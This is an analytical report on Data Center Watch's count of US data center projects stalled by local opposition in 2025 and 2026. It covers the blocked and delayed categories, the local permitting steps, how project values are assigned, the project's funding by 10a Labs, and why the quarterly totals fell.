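# Local opposition to US data centers in the second quarter of 2026: what Data Center Watch counted and what it means

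## What did Data Center Watch report in September 2026?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 data center projects in the United States between April and June 2026, worth about $68 billion in all, according to a count that Data Center Watch released in September. Data Center Watch is a research project that tracks such opposition. A data center is a building or campus of computers that stores data and runs software, including AI models. The 45 projects made up more than half of the large ones that Data Center Watch began tracking during the quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). (So the share is of newly tracked proposals, not of everything under construction.)

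The previous quarter was worse for developers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects worth approximately $130 billion from January to March, the highest quarterly total on record and about as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter, the number of projects fell by 40 percent and their value by nearly half. This might mean that opposition weakened, or just that fewer proposals came up for a decision.

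The $68 billion total includes both blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, defines a blocked project as one that has definitively halted because local authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew in the face of opposition. A delayed project has lost its original timeline, but the developer is still seeking approval. Press coverage of the September figures often missed this distinction. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, applied "blocked" to the entire sum, while the Los Angeles Times headline described the projects as "on hold". Bloomberg, which ran the story first, on September 21, used "disrupted", the only one of the three terms that covers both outcomes. In the first report, blocked projects made up $18 billion of the $64 billion and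 delayed projects made up $46 billion. If the second quarter of 2026 had a similar split, developers were still trying to build most of the $68 billion worth of projects.

Data Center Watch also counted 843 groups opposing data centers, in every state except Hawaii. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported counts of 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March. The total therefore more than doubled in the first quarter, but rose by only ten in the second. Miquel Vila, the project's lead analyst, told Bloomberg that "new groups continue to emerge". That is consistent with the net gain of ten, and more than ten may have emerged if older groups dropped off the list.

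Data Center Watch defines a group broadly. Its first report included small circles of neighbors with no legal structure, who typically come together over a single proposal and work through social media, petitions and comments at public meetings. It also included formal organizations such as local chapters of the Sierra Club, which often have paid staff and can afford lawsuits, and groups that fight the power lines or power plants a data center would need. If the same rules still apply, a dozen neighbors with a web page add one to the 843, the same as a chapter of a national environmental organization. The number therefore gives a decent idea of how far opposition has spread, but not of how many people are involved.

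Data Center Watch also found that 30 statehouses introduced or adopted measures on where data centers may go or on their use of electricity or water. This figure counts a bill that dies in committee the same as a signed law, so it shows how widely legislators took up the subject but gives little indication of how many states changed their rules.

More than 500,000 people signed a Change.org petition against one proposed data center in Tennessee during the quarter. TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch, reports that this was more than a third of all signatures on the platform in that period. The comparison is presumably with signatures on data center petitions only, because Change.org hosts campaigns on every subject and a total of under 1.5 million signatures in three months would be very low for it. The signature count doesn't show how many signers live in or near Tennessee.

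### Why the projects are so large

Data centers, which run email, banking and streaming video, have existed for decades, and for most of that time few people outside Northern Virginia and a handful of other hubs thought much about them. AI increased their scale. To train a large model, a company splits one enormous calculation among thousands of specialized chips, which work best close together because they constantly exchange intermediate results. Nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needs more electricity, water or both to remove it. Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, takes more chips after training. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are the main builders and customers of the largest facilities, usually called "hyperscale".

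Developers describe a campus by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or, for the biggest, gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt running around the clock matches the average use of roughly 800,000 homes. Campuses don't run at their full rating all the time, so this somewhat overstates their consumption.

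Even the smaller disputed projects are substantial by that measure. Data Center Watch's first report looked for opposition in states where the biggest technology companies had projects of more than 50 megawatts under way, and 50 megawatts is about as much power as 40,000 homes use. Natelli Investments proposed a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, and withdrew it in early 2026. It would have used as much power as about 200,000 homes, and its six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, would have stood on 190 acres. A much larger project in Box Elder County, Utah, is backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. Spotlight PA (2026) gives its area as 40,000 acres, between two and three times the size of Manhattan. Rogelberg puts its cost at $100 billion, which is more than the combined value of all 45 projects stalled in the second quarter.

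The consultancy Deloitte projects that data center power demand will rise fivefold over about a decade, to 176 gigawatts. Fortune (2025) compares that to the power grids of Australia and the United Kingdom combined. Land near existing hubs is limited, and developers have moved into rural counties. Vila told Rogelberg that residents and officials there have little experience of building on this scale.

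### Who has to say yes

A developer first needs a landowner's consent. Developers often take out an option, a right to buy the land later at an agreed price, so that they aren't stuck with the site if the approvals fail. Other landowners can matter too, because a large campus may need a new transmission line across their land. In April 2025, Data Center Watch's newsletter reported that the energy company PSEG was suing more than 100 Maryland landowners who had blocked surveys for a line meant to serve future data centers.

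Zoning is the local law that sets out what an owner may build on each piece of land. If the existing zoning already allows a data center, the developer can proceed by right, which means officials check the plans against written standards and nobody votes on whether the community wants the project. If it doesn't, the developer has to ask for either a rezoning, which changes what may be built on the land, or a special or conditional use permit, which leaves the zoning alone and allows one particular use on stated terms. Officials have far more freedom to refuse these requests, and they generally hold public hearings first. Fortune (2026) describes an exchange of this kind in East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, where a resident, Larry Shank, asked the township supervisors, "Would you want this built in your backyard?"

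A planning or zoning commission usually reviews the request first and makes a recommendation or an initial decision, and then an elected council or board makes the final one. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. The developer still needed the planning and zoning commission to approve a detailed site plan. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission denied a conditional use permit in March 2024, and the city council approved it on appeal in August. In Culpeper County, Virginia, the planning commission unanimously rejected a 426-acre rezoning for a $12 billion project in June 2024, and the county's elected board still hadn't decided nine months later. A commission's rejection is often not final, which helps explain why Data Center Watch's first report lists all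 three projects as delayed.

In Henrico County, Virginia, the company DC Blox cut its planned data center space by two thirds to use the by-right route. It had first applied to build up to 195,000 square feet. The planning commission put off the application in July 2024 over noise and appearance, and the company withdrew it in November. Three months later, DC Blox proposed a single-story building of 65,000 square feet on a part of the same property that needed no rezoning. The new plan still needed site plan approval.

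After a data center campus wins local approval, the utility still has to agree to connect it, and for a large campus it often has to build a substation and new lines. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a 300-megawatt project by three votes to two in October 2024, but the utility, Dominion Energy, still had to install a substation and lines. State agencies also get involved at this stage. Fairfax County's board gave initial approval in September 2024 to a data center near the Bren Mar neighborhood, but the remaining decision, on a substation and transmission lines close to homes, belonged to Virginia's State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. The residents who had fought the data center then took their case to the commission.

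The last items on the list are environmental and operating permits, which depend heavily on a campus's design. A campus with its own gas turbines, for example, needs a permit for their emissions. Gravel2Gavel (2025), a law firm's guide for the industry, lists environmental approvals and operating permits alongside zoning and land-use entitlements, the legal rights to build a particular thing on a particular site. Gravel2Gavel (2026) adds a permitting checklist and more material on obtaining power, which it describes as increasingly central.

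Any of these governments may also adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving new projects. Unlike a ban, a moratorium has an end date, and officials normally use the time to write rules. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium for this purpose on June 30, 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). States can also adopt moratoriums, and can limit them to large facilities. A bill in Maine would have held up data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to the University of Florida.

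The federal government plays little part in this sequence. Data Center Watch pointed out in its first report that local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a White House that wants data centers has limited control over delays. A few dozen residents at a county hearing are speaking to officials who can refuse the project and who need their votes.

### Who is behind the count

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security company, which also funds it according to Exponent (2025). Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* remarks that Data Center Watch sounds a bit like an activist group. Built In's *10a Labs*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists 28 employees at the company. Its main business is attacking AI systems on purpose to find out how they misbehave, known as red teaming, and collecting intelligence on people who might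 misuse them. 10a Labs' *AI Red Teamer, Cyber*, a job advertisement, names "frontier AI labs" and "Fortune 10 companies" among those who rely on the company.

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a security firm. Its researchers read local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements, and record who opposes what. In *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*, Jackson and Totoni (2026) cited a Data Center Watch job posting that described the task as tracking "political risks emerging from local opposition to data centers", which they read as the language of intelligence gathering. A representative told them that the project does not hire separately from 10a Labs.

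Data Center Watch calls its research "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". "Nonpartisan" seems fair, since the first report counted both Republican and Democratic officials among the opponents and expressly declined to judge the merits of residents' concerns. But "political risk" is a phrase for people with money in a project, and the natural customers for this research are developers, investors, lenders and utilities. They have more reason to pay for a warning when opposition looks large and growing, which gives Data Center Watch an incentive to count generously. 10a Labs also says it serves leading AI companies, and some companies in that industry need the disputed data centers, which is a separate potential conflict of interest. Jackson and Totoni report no instance of a client influencing the count.

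There is some evidence that Data Center Watch did not seriously inflate its figures. Its second-quarter total was barely half the first quarter's, which a group seeking ever more alarming headlines would be unlikely to publish. Its first report also carried a prominent warning that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since power supply, regulation and the market also play a part. Developers who buy the detailed report know the facts about their own projects, so careless entries carry some commercial risk.

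Outsiders can no longer check Data Center Watch's totals. Its first report was published free and in full, with a list of 16 projects that anyone can add up. The blocked projects come to $17.8 billion and the delayed ones to about $46.7 billion, close to the published $18 billion and $46 billion. The list also shows that a single Virginia development, the $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway, accounts for 38 percent of the listed value, and that three projects have no value attached.

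Data Center Watch has made only summaries public for 2026. It sold its first-quarter findings as a ten-slide presentation and put the project-level data in a longer report, whose price it gives on request. The second-quarter report is also for sale. Without the project-level data, readers can't tell whether the $68 billion comes from 45 projects of around $1.5 billion each or from two or three very large projects and many small ones, or whether a project that stalled in March appears again in June.

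The number of press stories doesn't do much to confirm the $68 billion figure, because they all repeat one measurement. According to 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Bloomberg story, Data Center Watch gave its findings to Bloomberg, and other outlets then repeated the figures. Anyone can still read the free newsletter, which names individual disputes as they happen. In March 2026, it recorded a 5–0 vote by Archbald, Pennsylvania, against a campus called Project Scott. A reader could check such entries against council minutes and local papers and rebuild part of the list, but not the dollar values that Data Center Watch assigned to it.

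## How does a project come to be counted, and at what value?

Data Center Watch has publicly explained how it builds its list only in a short method note in its first report, which found $64 billion of stalled projects up to March 2025. Its free summaries since then give totals and dates but no method. To interpret the $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026, readers have to start from the older rules, which Data Center Watch may have changed.

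### How a dispute gets onto the list

Data Center Watch starts its search with the opponents. It has described its work as monitoring activist groups, elected officials and organizing on social media, and the method note describes a database of activists and of officials involved in blocking or delaying projects. It presumably learns of developers' plans through the fights over them. According to Exponent, large language models helped human analysts compile the first report. The method note doesn't mention the models, and there is no public error rate for them.

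One practical reason to work this way is that nobody keeps an official register of planned data centers. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that planned power plants are listed in public queues that anyone can download, but data centers have no such queue. Developers also often operate through holding companies for as long as they can (Meta used one called Wildcat LLC). Nondisclosure agreements hide more. In S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026), Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, complained that these agreements keep figures on energy and water use from the public. A proposal that fails while it is still secret leaves no petition or hearing, so Data Center Watch is unlikely to find it.

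Readers can trace the evidence for Data Center Watch's first report because the PDF edition links its entries to local newspapers, trade publications, county documents and Facebook pages. The entry for Peculiar, Missouri, for example, links to the opponents' Facebook group and to stories in the Washington Post and the New York Times.

Data Center Watch says it tracks "large-scale" projects but gives no minimum size. It used a 50-megawatt threshold to choose 28 states to search, but apparently did not apply that threshold to individual projects, since its list includes a $100 million proposal in Cascade Locks, Oregon, and a Virginia proposal of exactly 50 megawatts. By 2026, it was finding opposition groups in 49 states, so it evidently no longer limits its search to the original 28. Searching more states turns up more disputes even if opposition has not grown, so the early totals are a poor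 baseline for the recent ones.

Data Center Watch also does not publish a minimum level of opposition, such as a number of objectors or signatures. Its definition covers any effort to obstruct a data center or its power supply, including campaigns for stricter zoning or higher taxes. Later wording extends beyond neighbors. An Associated Press story in Fortune attributed the stalled projects of spring 2025 to local opposition "and state-level pushback", and Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* lists the rollback of tax breaks as one reason companies suspended major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota. A company that stops because a legislature has ended its tax exemption has met political resistance, but not quite what most readers understand by "local opposition".

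Some resistance starts before there is a project to count. Data Center Watch wrote in its first-quarter 2026 report, quoted by Rogelberg, that "the mere rumor of a data center" was sometimes enough to set off organized resistance. Communities also push for moratoriums before developers can apply for permits, as 凤凰网 noted in its account of the September figures. A developer who stays away because of a moratorium has filed no application and may have announced no budget. Data Center Watch has not made public whether it counts such cases.

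### Blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch classes each project on its list as blocked or delayed. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer instead withdraws and proposes something similar at another site nearby, Data Center Watch counts the new proposal as a separate project and the old one stays blocked.

These are the 16 projects in the first report, with their status as of March 2025:

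| Project | Value | Listed as | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | $14 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew |
| Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City removed data centers from its zoning code |
| Chesterton, Indiana | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew |
| Henrico County, Virginia | $500 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then proposed a smaller building |
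| Catlett Station, Virginia | $400 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew before a hearing |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon | $100 million | Blocked | Port authority canceled it after a recall election |
| PW Digital Gateway, Virginia | $24.7 billion | Delayed | Opponents' lawsuits continued |
| Culpeper County, Virginia | $12 billion | Delayed | County board had not decided |
| King George, Virginia | $6 billion | Delayed | New county board reopened the agreement |
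| Powhatan County, Virginia | $3 billion | Delayed | County approved it; power lines still to come |
| Fort Worth, Texas | $750 million | Delayed | Council approved zoning; site plan outstanding |
| Plaza 500, Virginia | $165 million | Delayed | State decision on power lines pending |
| Santa Clara, California | $79 million | Delayed | City approved it; five months behind schedule |
| Warrenton, Virginia | Undisclosed | Delayed | Court order halted it for at least a year |
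| Burns Harbor, Indiana | Undisclosed | Delayed | Developer withdrew, planning to revise |
| Ashton, Manassas, Virginia | Undisclosed | Delayed | County postponed the hearing twice |

The distinction between blocked and delayed projects is sometimes unclear. DC Blox returned to its Henrico County site with a smaller building, which looks like a revival, yet Data Center Watch kept the original $500 million under "blocked". It counts the Burns Harbor project as delayed, although Provident Realty Advisors withdrew its petition and still hadn't submitted a new one five months later.

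"Blocked" also doesn't always mean that a developer left the area. Tract withdrew its $14 billion Arizona project in May 2024, and in August it announced a similar one near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Under the rule for nearby sites, the first project still counts as blocked. That is a reasonable record of what happened at the first site, but the region may well have lost little investment. Tract's project makes up 79 percent of the blocked value in the report.

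Seven of the ten delayed projects had already received at least one major approval, and those seven account for about three quarters of the delayed value.

There doesn't seem to be a public split between blocked and delayed projects for the second quarter of 2026. TechSpot and 凤凰网 give only the combined figure of $68 billion, and Data Center Watch's free summary of the first quarter also gave only a combined figure. One or two giant projects determine the ratio in the first report, so it is of little use for estimating the split in a new quarter. Blocked projects made up 28 percent of the value in that report, which would mean about $19 billion of the $68 billion, but without Tract's project the share drops below 8 percent. If the whole $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway moved from delayed to blocked, the share would jump to 66 percent. In July 2026, QTS, which had been developing that project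 alongside Compass Datacenters, abandoned its plan for 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield, according to S&P Global.

Fortune (2026) reported that Data Center Watch had found 48 blocked or delayed projects in 2025. Heatmap Pro, a research service that counted only cancellations, found 25 that year, according to Gizmodo. The gap suggests that delays were a large part of Data Center Watch's count, but the comparison is rough because the lists were compiled separately and may not overlap much.

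The split matters because a two-month delay and a permanent refusal add the same sum to the total. The 300-megawatt campus in Powhatan County, for example, would add $3 billion in either case. If it opens two months late, the country goes without 50 megawatt-years of capacity (300 megawatts for a sixth of a year). If the county had refused it permanently and nobody had built a substitute, the loss over 30 years would be 9,000 megawatt-years, or 180 times as much. (Exponent gives 30 to 50 years as the intended life of a data center.)

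A short delay to a large project could distort the quarterly total. The definition of a delay includes temporary permit denials and has no minimum length, so a setback of a few weeks could qualify. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later anyway. It isn't public whether Data Center Watch counted Saline, but a project of that size would make up nearly a quarter of the $68 billion.

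### Where the dollar values come from

Data Center Watch's dollar figures, which it calls "potential investment", appear to be mostly the sums that developers or local officials announced. Many are round, and some look like rule-of-thumb estimates. DC Blox's 50 megawatts for $500 million and Province Group's 300 megawatts for $3 billion, in Powhatan County, both come to exactly $10 million per megawatt. Data Center Watch doesn't say whether its values include servers and chips or only land and buildings. Including servers and chips could raise the value of a campus a great deal, so two developers with identical plans might announce very different sums.

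In at least one case, Data Center Watch used the price of the property as the project's value. The $79 million it listed for Santa Clara is what the developer, GI Partners, paid for the property, not the cost of a four-story data center on it. Yet Data Center Watch listed the investment in Amazon's Warrenton project as undisclosed, even though the land cost $39 million. The amounts are trivial next to $64 billion, but the inconsistency suggests that it didn't apply a strict rule.

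The sums also cover many years. Developers build large campuses in phases, and the announced value is for the finished campus, often with no commitment to build every phase. Data Center Watch counts the full value in the period when the dispute occurs. So even without opposition, companies would not have spent the $68 billion between April and June, and expressing it as a percentage of a quarter's construction spending would be meaningless.

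Undisclosed values, by contrast, make the total too low. The 2025 total in Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* covers "projects with publicly disclosed values", so a project without one adds to the count but not to the dollar total. In the first report, three of the 16 projects have no disclosed value. Giving each of them the median value of the other 13, $1.3 billion, would raise the total by about $4 billion, or 6 percent. Giving each the average, about $5 billion, would raise it by 23 percent. The median is probably the better guess, because three huge projects make up 79 percent of the total and pull the average up. But two of the three projects without a disclosed value were Amazon's, and these may have been worth more than the median, since Amazon's project in King George was worth $6 billion.

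The same update gives two values for the projects blocked or delayed in 2025, $152 billion and $156 billion, with no explanation for the difference. The smaller figure refers to local opposition and the larger one to "coordinated local opposition, moratoria, and litigation", so the extra $4 billion might be projects that only a moratorium or a lawsuit held up. I would guess from the size of the gap that someone more likely added a late entry and updated only one of the two figures.

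Data Center Watch presumably stands by the larger figure, since Vila gave that one to Fortune. The two figures differ by less than 3 percent, which is smaller than the uncertainty from undisclosed values alone.

### Whether opposition was the cause

Data Center Watch usually writes that projects stalled "amid" opposition, which is a weaker claim than saying they stalled because of it. But it counts a withdrawn project as blocked only if the developer withdrew in response to local opposition, so someone has to judge the developer's reasons. In the first report, four of the six blocked projects were withdrawals, and they account for 91 percent of the blocked value. Local authorities stopped the other two, worth $1.6 billion together.

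Developers have reasons to be vague about their motives. When Natelli Investments withdrew its proposal in Wake County, North Carolina, it cited changes to the zoning ordinance that had pushed back construction. Residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings, as Rogelberg describes. Officials may have changed the ordinance partly because of pressure from residents, in which case both the ordinance and the opposition contributed to the withdrawal. The cause of the delay to the $12 billion project in Culpeper County is harder to determine. Residents objected, but the county board put off its decision at the developer's request. The developer may have wanted time to win over the board, or may not have had a customer yet.

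Many projects run late without any protest. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, according to figures from the research firm Sightline in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If a developer is already waiting for a grid connection when residents start to object, the project can meet the definition of a delay even though the objections did not slow it down. Cancellations raise a similar problem. SemiAnalysis, a firm that models the data center industry, argues that the market has a structural oversupply of early-stage projects, many of them speculative. A developer with no tenant and no power supply might have given up anyway, and local opposition is a less embarrassing reason to give investors.

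Exponent made a stronger criticism of the first report, claiming that local groups hadn't opposed several of the large projects listed as blocked. This criticism seems mistaken, because all six blocked entries describe local opposition. The rule Exponent quotes as support, about new proposals at nearby sites, concerns how to count a project, not whether anyone opposed it. Exponent's point that permitting and regulatory changes also caused delays is better supported, and Data Center Watch concedes it in its own caveat.

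### The same project in two quarters

A lawsuit or a deferred vote can delay a project for years, and Data Center Watch hasn't published a rule for counting projects that remain delayed from one quarter to the next. It might count each project once, when the delay begins, or again in every quarter with a new setback. Either method would be defensible for a single quarter, but with the second, adding quarters together could count the same project more than once.

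If Data Center Watch counts QTS's withdrawal from the PW Digital Gateway as a new event, the project's full value will appear again in the third quarter of 2026, and a running total would include it at least twice. Any other setback between the first count and the withdrawal could have added it a third time.

The reporting periods aren't perfectly separate either. The first report covers May 2024 to March 2025, but its list includes the Cascade Locks project, which the port authority canceled in July 2023. The next period starts in "late March" 2025, so the two may overlap by a few days. The report on the second quarter of 2026 came out nearly three months after the quarter ended. A project that stalled in May could have won approval by August, and Data Center Watch hasn't said publicly whether it would then have removed the project from its count.

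Data Center Watch counted "at least" 75 projects in the first quarter. That wording allows only for disputes the researchers missed, but the true number would be lower if the count included projects that would have failed anyway or that also appeared in an earlier quarter. 凤凰网's wording for the second quarter, "about 45", is safer because it allows for errors in both directions.

### More than half of what?

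Stalled projects made up "more than half" of newly tracked projects, so if all 45 stalled projects were newly tracked, that group had fewer than 90 projects. If only 30 of the 45 were newly tracked and the percentage refers to those 30, the group had fewer than 60.

Read literally, TechSpot's sentence puts all 45 projects in the newly tracked group, which would rule out repeats from the first quarter. But a newly tracked project isn't necessarily newly proposed. Data Center Watch might start following a two-year-old plan because residents have begun to fight it.

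The speed of the setbacks also suggests that Data Center Watch adds most projects to its list only once opponents have organized. Local approvals are slow, and in Fort Worth and Santa Clara the step from commission to council alone took months. If Data Center Watch tracked projects from the time they were filed, over half of all new proposals would have been filed, drawn opposition and stalled within the same three months, which would be surprising.

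In the second quarter of 2025, Data Center Watch found 53 groups fighting 30 projects, 20 of which were blocked or delayed, and described the result as 66 percent of "tracked protested projects". The Associated Press dropped the word "protested" and called the 20 projects two thirds of those that Data Center Watch was tracking. Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources in December 2025, did refer to protested projects but wrote that opponents had succeeded in "blocking" two of every three, although some were only delayed. If the 2026 figure was calculated the same way, "more than half" is roughly the success rate of organized opponents, with any delay counting as a success, and readers could infer little from it about the chances of a typical new data center.

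Other data can't supply the missing denominator, because researchers disagree about what counts as a planned data center. The policy newsletter Slow Boring compared the Pew Research Center's and the Manhattan Institute's charts of existing and planned data centers by state and found that they didn't match, partly because the Manhattan Institute used a looser definition of a plan. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026, so a group of nearly 90 in the United States in three months would have to include many smaller or older projects. Industrial Info's far broader list has 1,697 active US projects due to start construction between January 2025 and December 2027, an average of about 140 a quarter. That is well above the most that Data Center Watch could have begun tracking if all 45 stalled projects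 were new to its list.

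## Did opposition ease between the first and second quarters of 2026?

Probably not by much. Data Center Watch's count fell sharply, but moratoriums and petition signatures both rose in the same months, and there are reasons to think the first-quarter count was unusually high. These are the totals it has published since spring 2025:

| Period | Projects | Value | Average per project | Opposition groups at end of period |
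|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | 843 |

The averages here are simple divisions, and projects with no disclosed value pull them down.

The free summary for 2025 mentions only "dozens" of projects, and the figure of 48 comes from interviews with Vila. *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (Egan, 2026) gives the fullest count, with one project in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The first two add up to 16, the number of projects in Data Center Watch's first report, so the 48 probably continues the same list. Vila also told Egan that 31 of the 48 were canceled and 17 delayed. That is a much higher share of cancellations than in the first report, where six of the 16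 projects were blocked. If the second quarter of 2026 resembled 2025, about 29 of its 45 projects were canceled, although the delayed ones could still account for most of the dollar value.

Press coverage often misstated how the first quarter of 2026 compared with 2025. Data Center Watch wrote that the quarter roughly matched "the scale of all of 2025", which is true only of dollars ($130 billion in the quarter against $156 billion in 2025). The quarter's project count was more than 50% higher than the whole year's. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, in its summary of Stan (2026), applied "matching all of 2025" to both the project count and the dollar value. The headline on Rogelberg's article said the quarter's setbacks exceeded the previous year's, which is true of projects but not of dollars.

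Total value fell 48 percent, or $62 billion, from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, mostly because there were fewer projects. At the first quarter's average value, the second quarter's 45 projects would have been worth $78 billion, so the lower count accounts for about $52 billion of the drop. The other $10 billion or so comes from a lower average value per project, which might reflect a few more entries without a disclosed value rather than smaller projects.

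Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, however, the number of stalled projects more than doubled, from 20 to 45, while their total value fell by 31 percent. Some of the increase must come from Data Center Watch searching more states. The drop in average value, from $4.9 billion to $1.5 billion, also suggests that it now counts many disputes over smaller projects.

### How much a few projects can move the total

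One more project the size of the $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway would have raised the second-quarter total to about $93 billion, a 29 percent drop from the first quarter instead of 48 percent.

Larger projects than that now face delays. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, attribute those at Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, to local opposition, permitting and power supply. Project Jupiter alone is worth more than all the projects Data Center Watch counted in 2025. It can't be in either of the 2026 totals at full value, because neither is that large. If Data Center Watch adds it to a later quarter at full value, that quarter's total will be a record even if no other project stalls.

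The dollar total has also fallen steeply before. The second quarter of 2025 accounted for $98 billion of that year's $156 billion, which leaves at most $58 billion for the second half of the year. That is an average of at most $29 billion a quarter, at least 70 percent less than in the second quarter. The drop did not mean opposition was fading, because the total for the first quarter of 2026 was the highest on record.

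Eastmoney's *数据中心遭遇反对潮* (2026), a Chinese report on the September figures, notes that the number and value of affected projects fluctuate every quarter. The public series is too short to show how much fluctuation is normal. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) relayed the finding that the first quarter was the highest since tracking began in 2023, but Data Center Watch has published separate totals for only three quarters and combined the rest into longer periods.

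### Why the count might have fallen

If developers had proposed fewer data centers, there would have been fewer to oppose, but the industry shows little sign of slowing. Construction reached a record in the first half of 2026 and vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4 percent, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). In August, Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* described actual and planned spending as still surging, with four large technology companies raising their plans. Neither source counts new applications, however. Most buildings under construction in spring 2026 must have won approval earlier, and a company can raise its budget without looking for new sites. A temporary lull in applications is possible, but there is no direct evidence of one.

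The legislative calendar is another possible explanation. Most state legislatures work mainly between January and late spring. Data Center Watch reported that legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and that 14 states had proposals for a statewide moratorium. A developer might wait to see whether such a bill passes, and Data Center Watch could count the wait as a delay. Many sessions then wound down during the second quarter.

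I doubt this explains much. None of the 16 projects in the first report stalled over a state bill. State action can also affect projects at the end of a session, when bills become law. Data Center Watch's examples of projects suspended after states cut tax breaks, in Minnesota and South Dakota, come from its report on the second quarter of 2025. That quarter had by far the highest dollar total of the year.

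Developers may also have begun to avoid places that seemed likely to refuse them. Thompson and Richesin (2026) wrote in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* that pushback was starting to change how the industry operates. They cite a volunteer fire department in Oklahoma that turned down $250,000 from Google because it feared losing public support. That example shows how unpopular a project can be, but not where developers choose to build. Vincent gives more direct evidence, listing local approvals with power and fiber connections as constraints on where data centers can go. Data Center Watch's September briefing also links to an article about developers having second thoughts about Florida.

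Avoidance would lower the count of stalled projects even as opposition became more effective, because a developer who never applies can't be refused. But this effect should take time to appear, because developers choose a site, secure the land and prepare an application long before a council votes. They had probably picked most of the sites in dispute in April 2026 before the first quarter's surge. I expect avoidance to matter more in late 2026 and 2027.

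The same timing problem applies to moratoriums adopted before anyone has proposed a data center locally. Superior, Wisconsin, for example, adopted one in June after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring city. In April, *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) described local governments adopting, extending or replacing moratoriums almost weekly. The pace then jumped to 173 new data center moratoriums in June, compared with eight in June 2025, according to a chart in Davis and Olson's article based on Bommarito's data. By early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

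A moratorium in a place with no proposals doesn't add to Data Center Watch's count, and it may prevent a later dispute that would have been counted. But the June moratoriums came too late to prevent disputes in April and May. A moratorium that froze applications already under review would have raised the second-quarter count.

Late reporting doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Small disputes can take months to reach the press, so the newest quarter tends to look low at first. But Data Center Watch published its second-quarter figures about 12 weeks after the quarter ended, compared with about ten for the first, so it had slightly more time to find late cases. In late September, TechSpot was still giving 75 projects and $130 billion for the first quarter. If late cases were common, those figures should have grown over the summer, unless Data Center Watch doesn't revise old quarters.

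### What the number of groups suggests

Data Center Watch's list of opposition groups grew by 437 in the first quarter and by ten in the second. A change in how Data Center Watch found or listed groups seems more likely than a halt in organizing. Organizing is unlikely to stop that suddenly, especially in a quarter when towns and counties were adopting moratoriums at a record pace.

Data Center Watch may have recorded a lot of opposition in the first quarter that had started earlier. Its list of opposition groups covered 42 states at the end of 2025 and 49 three months later. The first-quarter report also describes statewide and national organizations joining the opposition, and many of those had probably existed for years before Data Center Watch had a reason to list them. A wider search would find older disputes as well as older groups. If that happened, some of the 75 projects had been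 in trouble since 2025, and the first quarter looked worse than it was. This would explain both the surge and the fall, but it's a guess. The starting dates of the 75 disputes would show whether it's right, but they aren't public.

The number of groups barely rose, which fits poorly with Vila's statement in September that new groups "continue to emerge". Unless Data Center Watch also removed inactive groups, only ten emerged in three months, very few for a movement that is supposedly still spreading. Vila also said that opposition was appearing in a wide range of states, but 49 were already on the list, so any further spread has to be to Hawaii or to new counties and towns in the other states.

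Vila's remaining claim, that petition signatures were still growing, has much better support. Data Center Watch counted just over 235,000 signatures in the first quarter, and the Tennessee petition alone collected more than twice as many in the second. That doesn't show that opposition doubled, since the petition may be an outlier and signing online takes a few seconds, but it is hard to reconcile with a public losing interest.

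Data Center Watch's report on the second quarter of 2025 put the share of tracked projects that stalled at 66 percent, and its report a year later put it at "more than half." This is a hint that opponents became less successful, but the two shares may not be based on the same group of projects, and "more than half" could also mean 66 percent.

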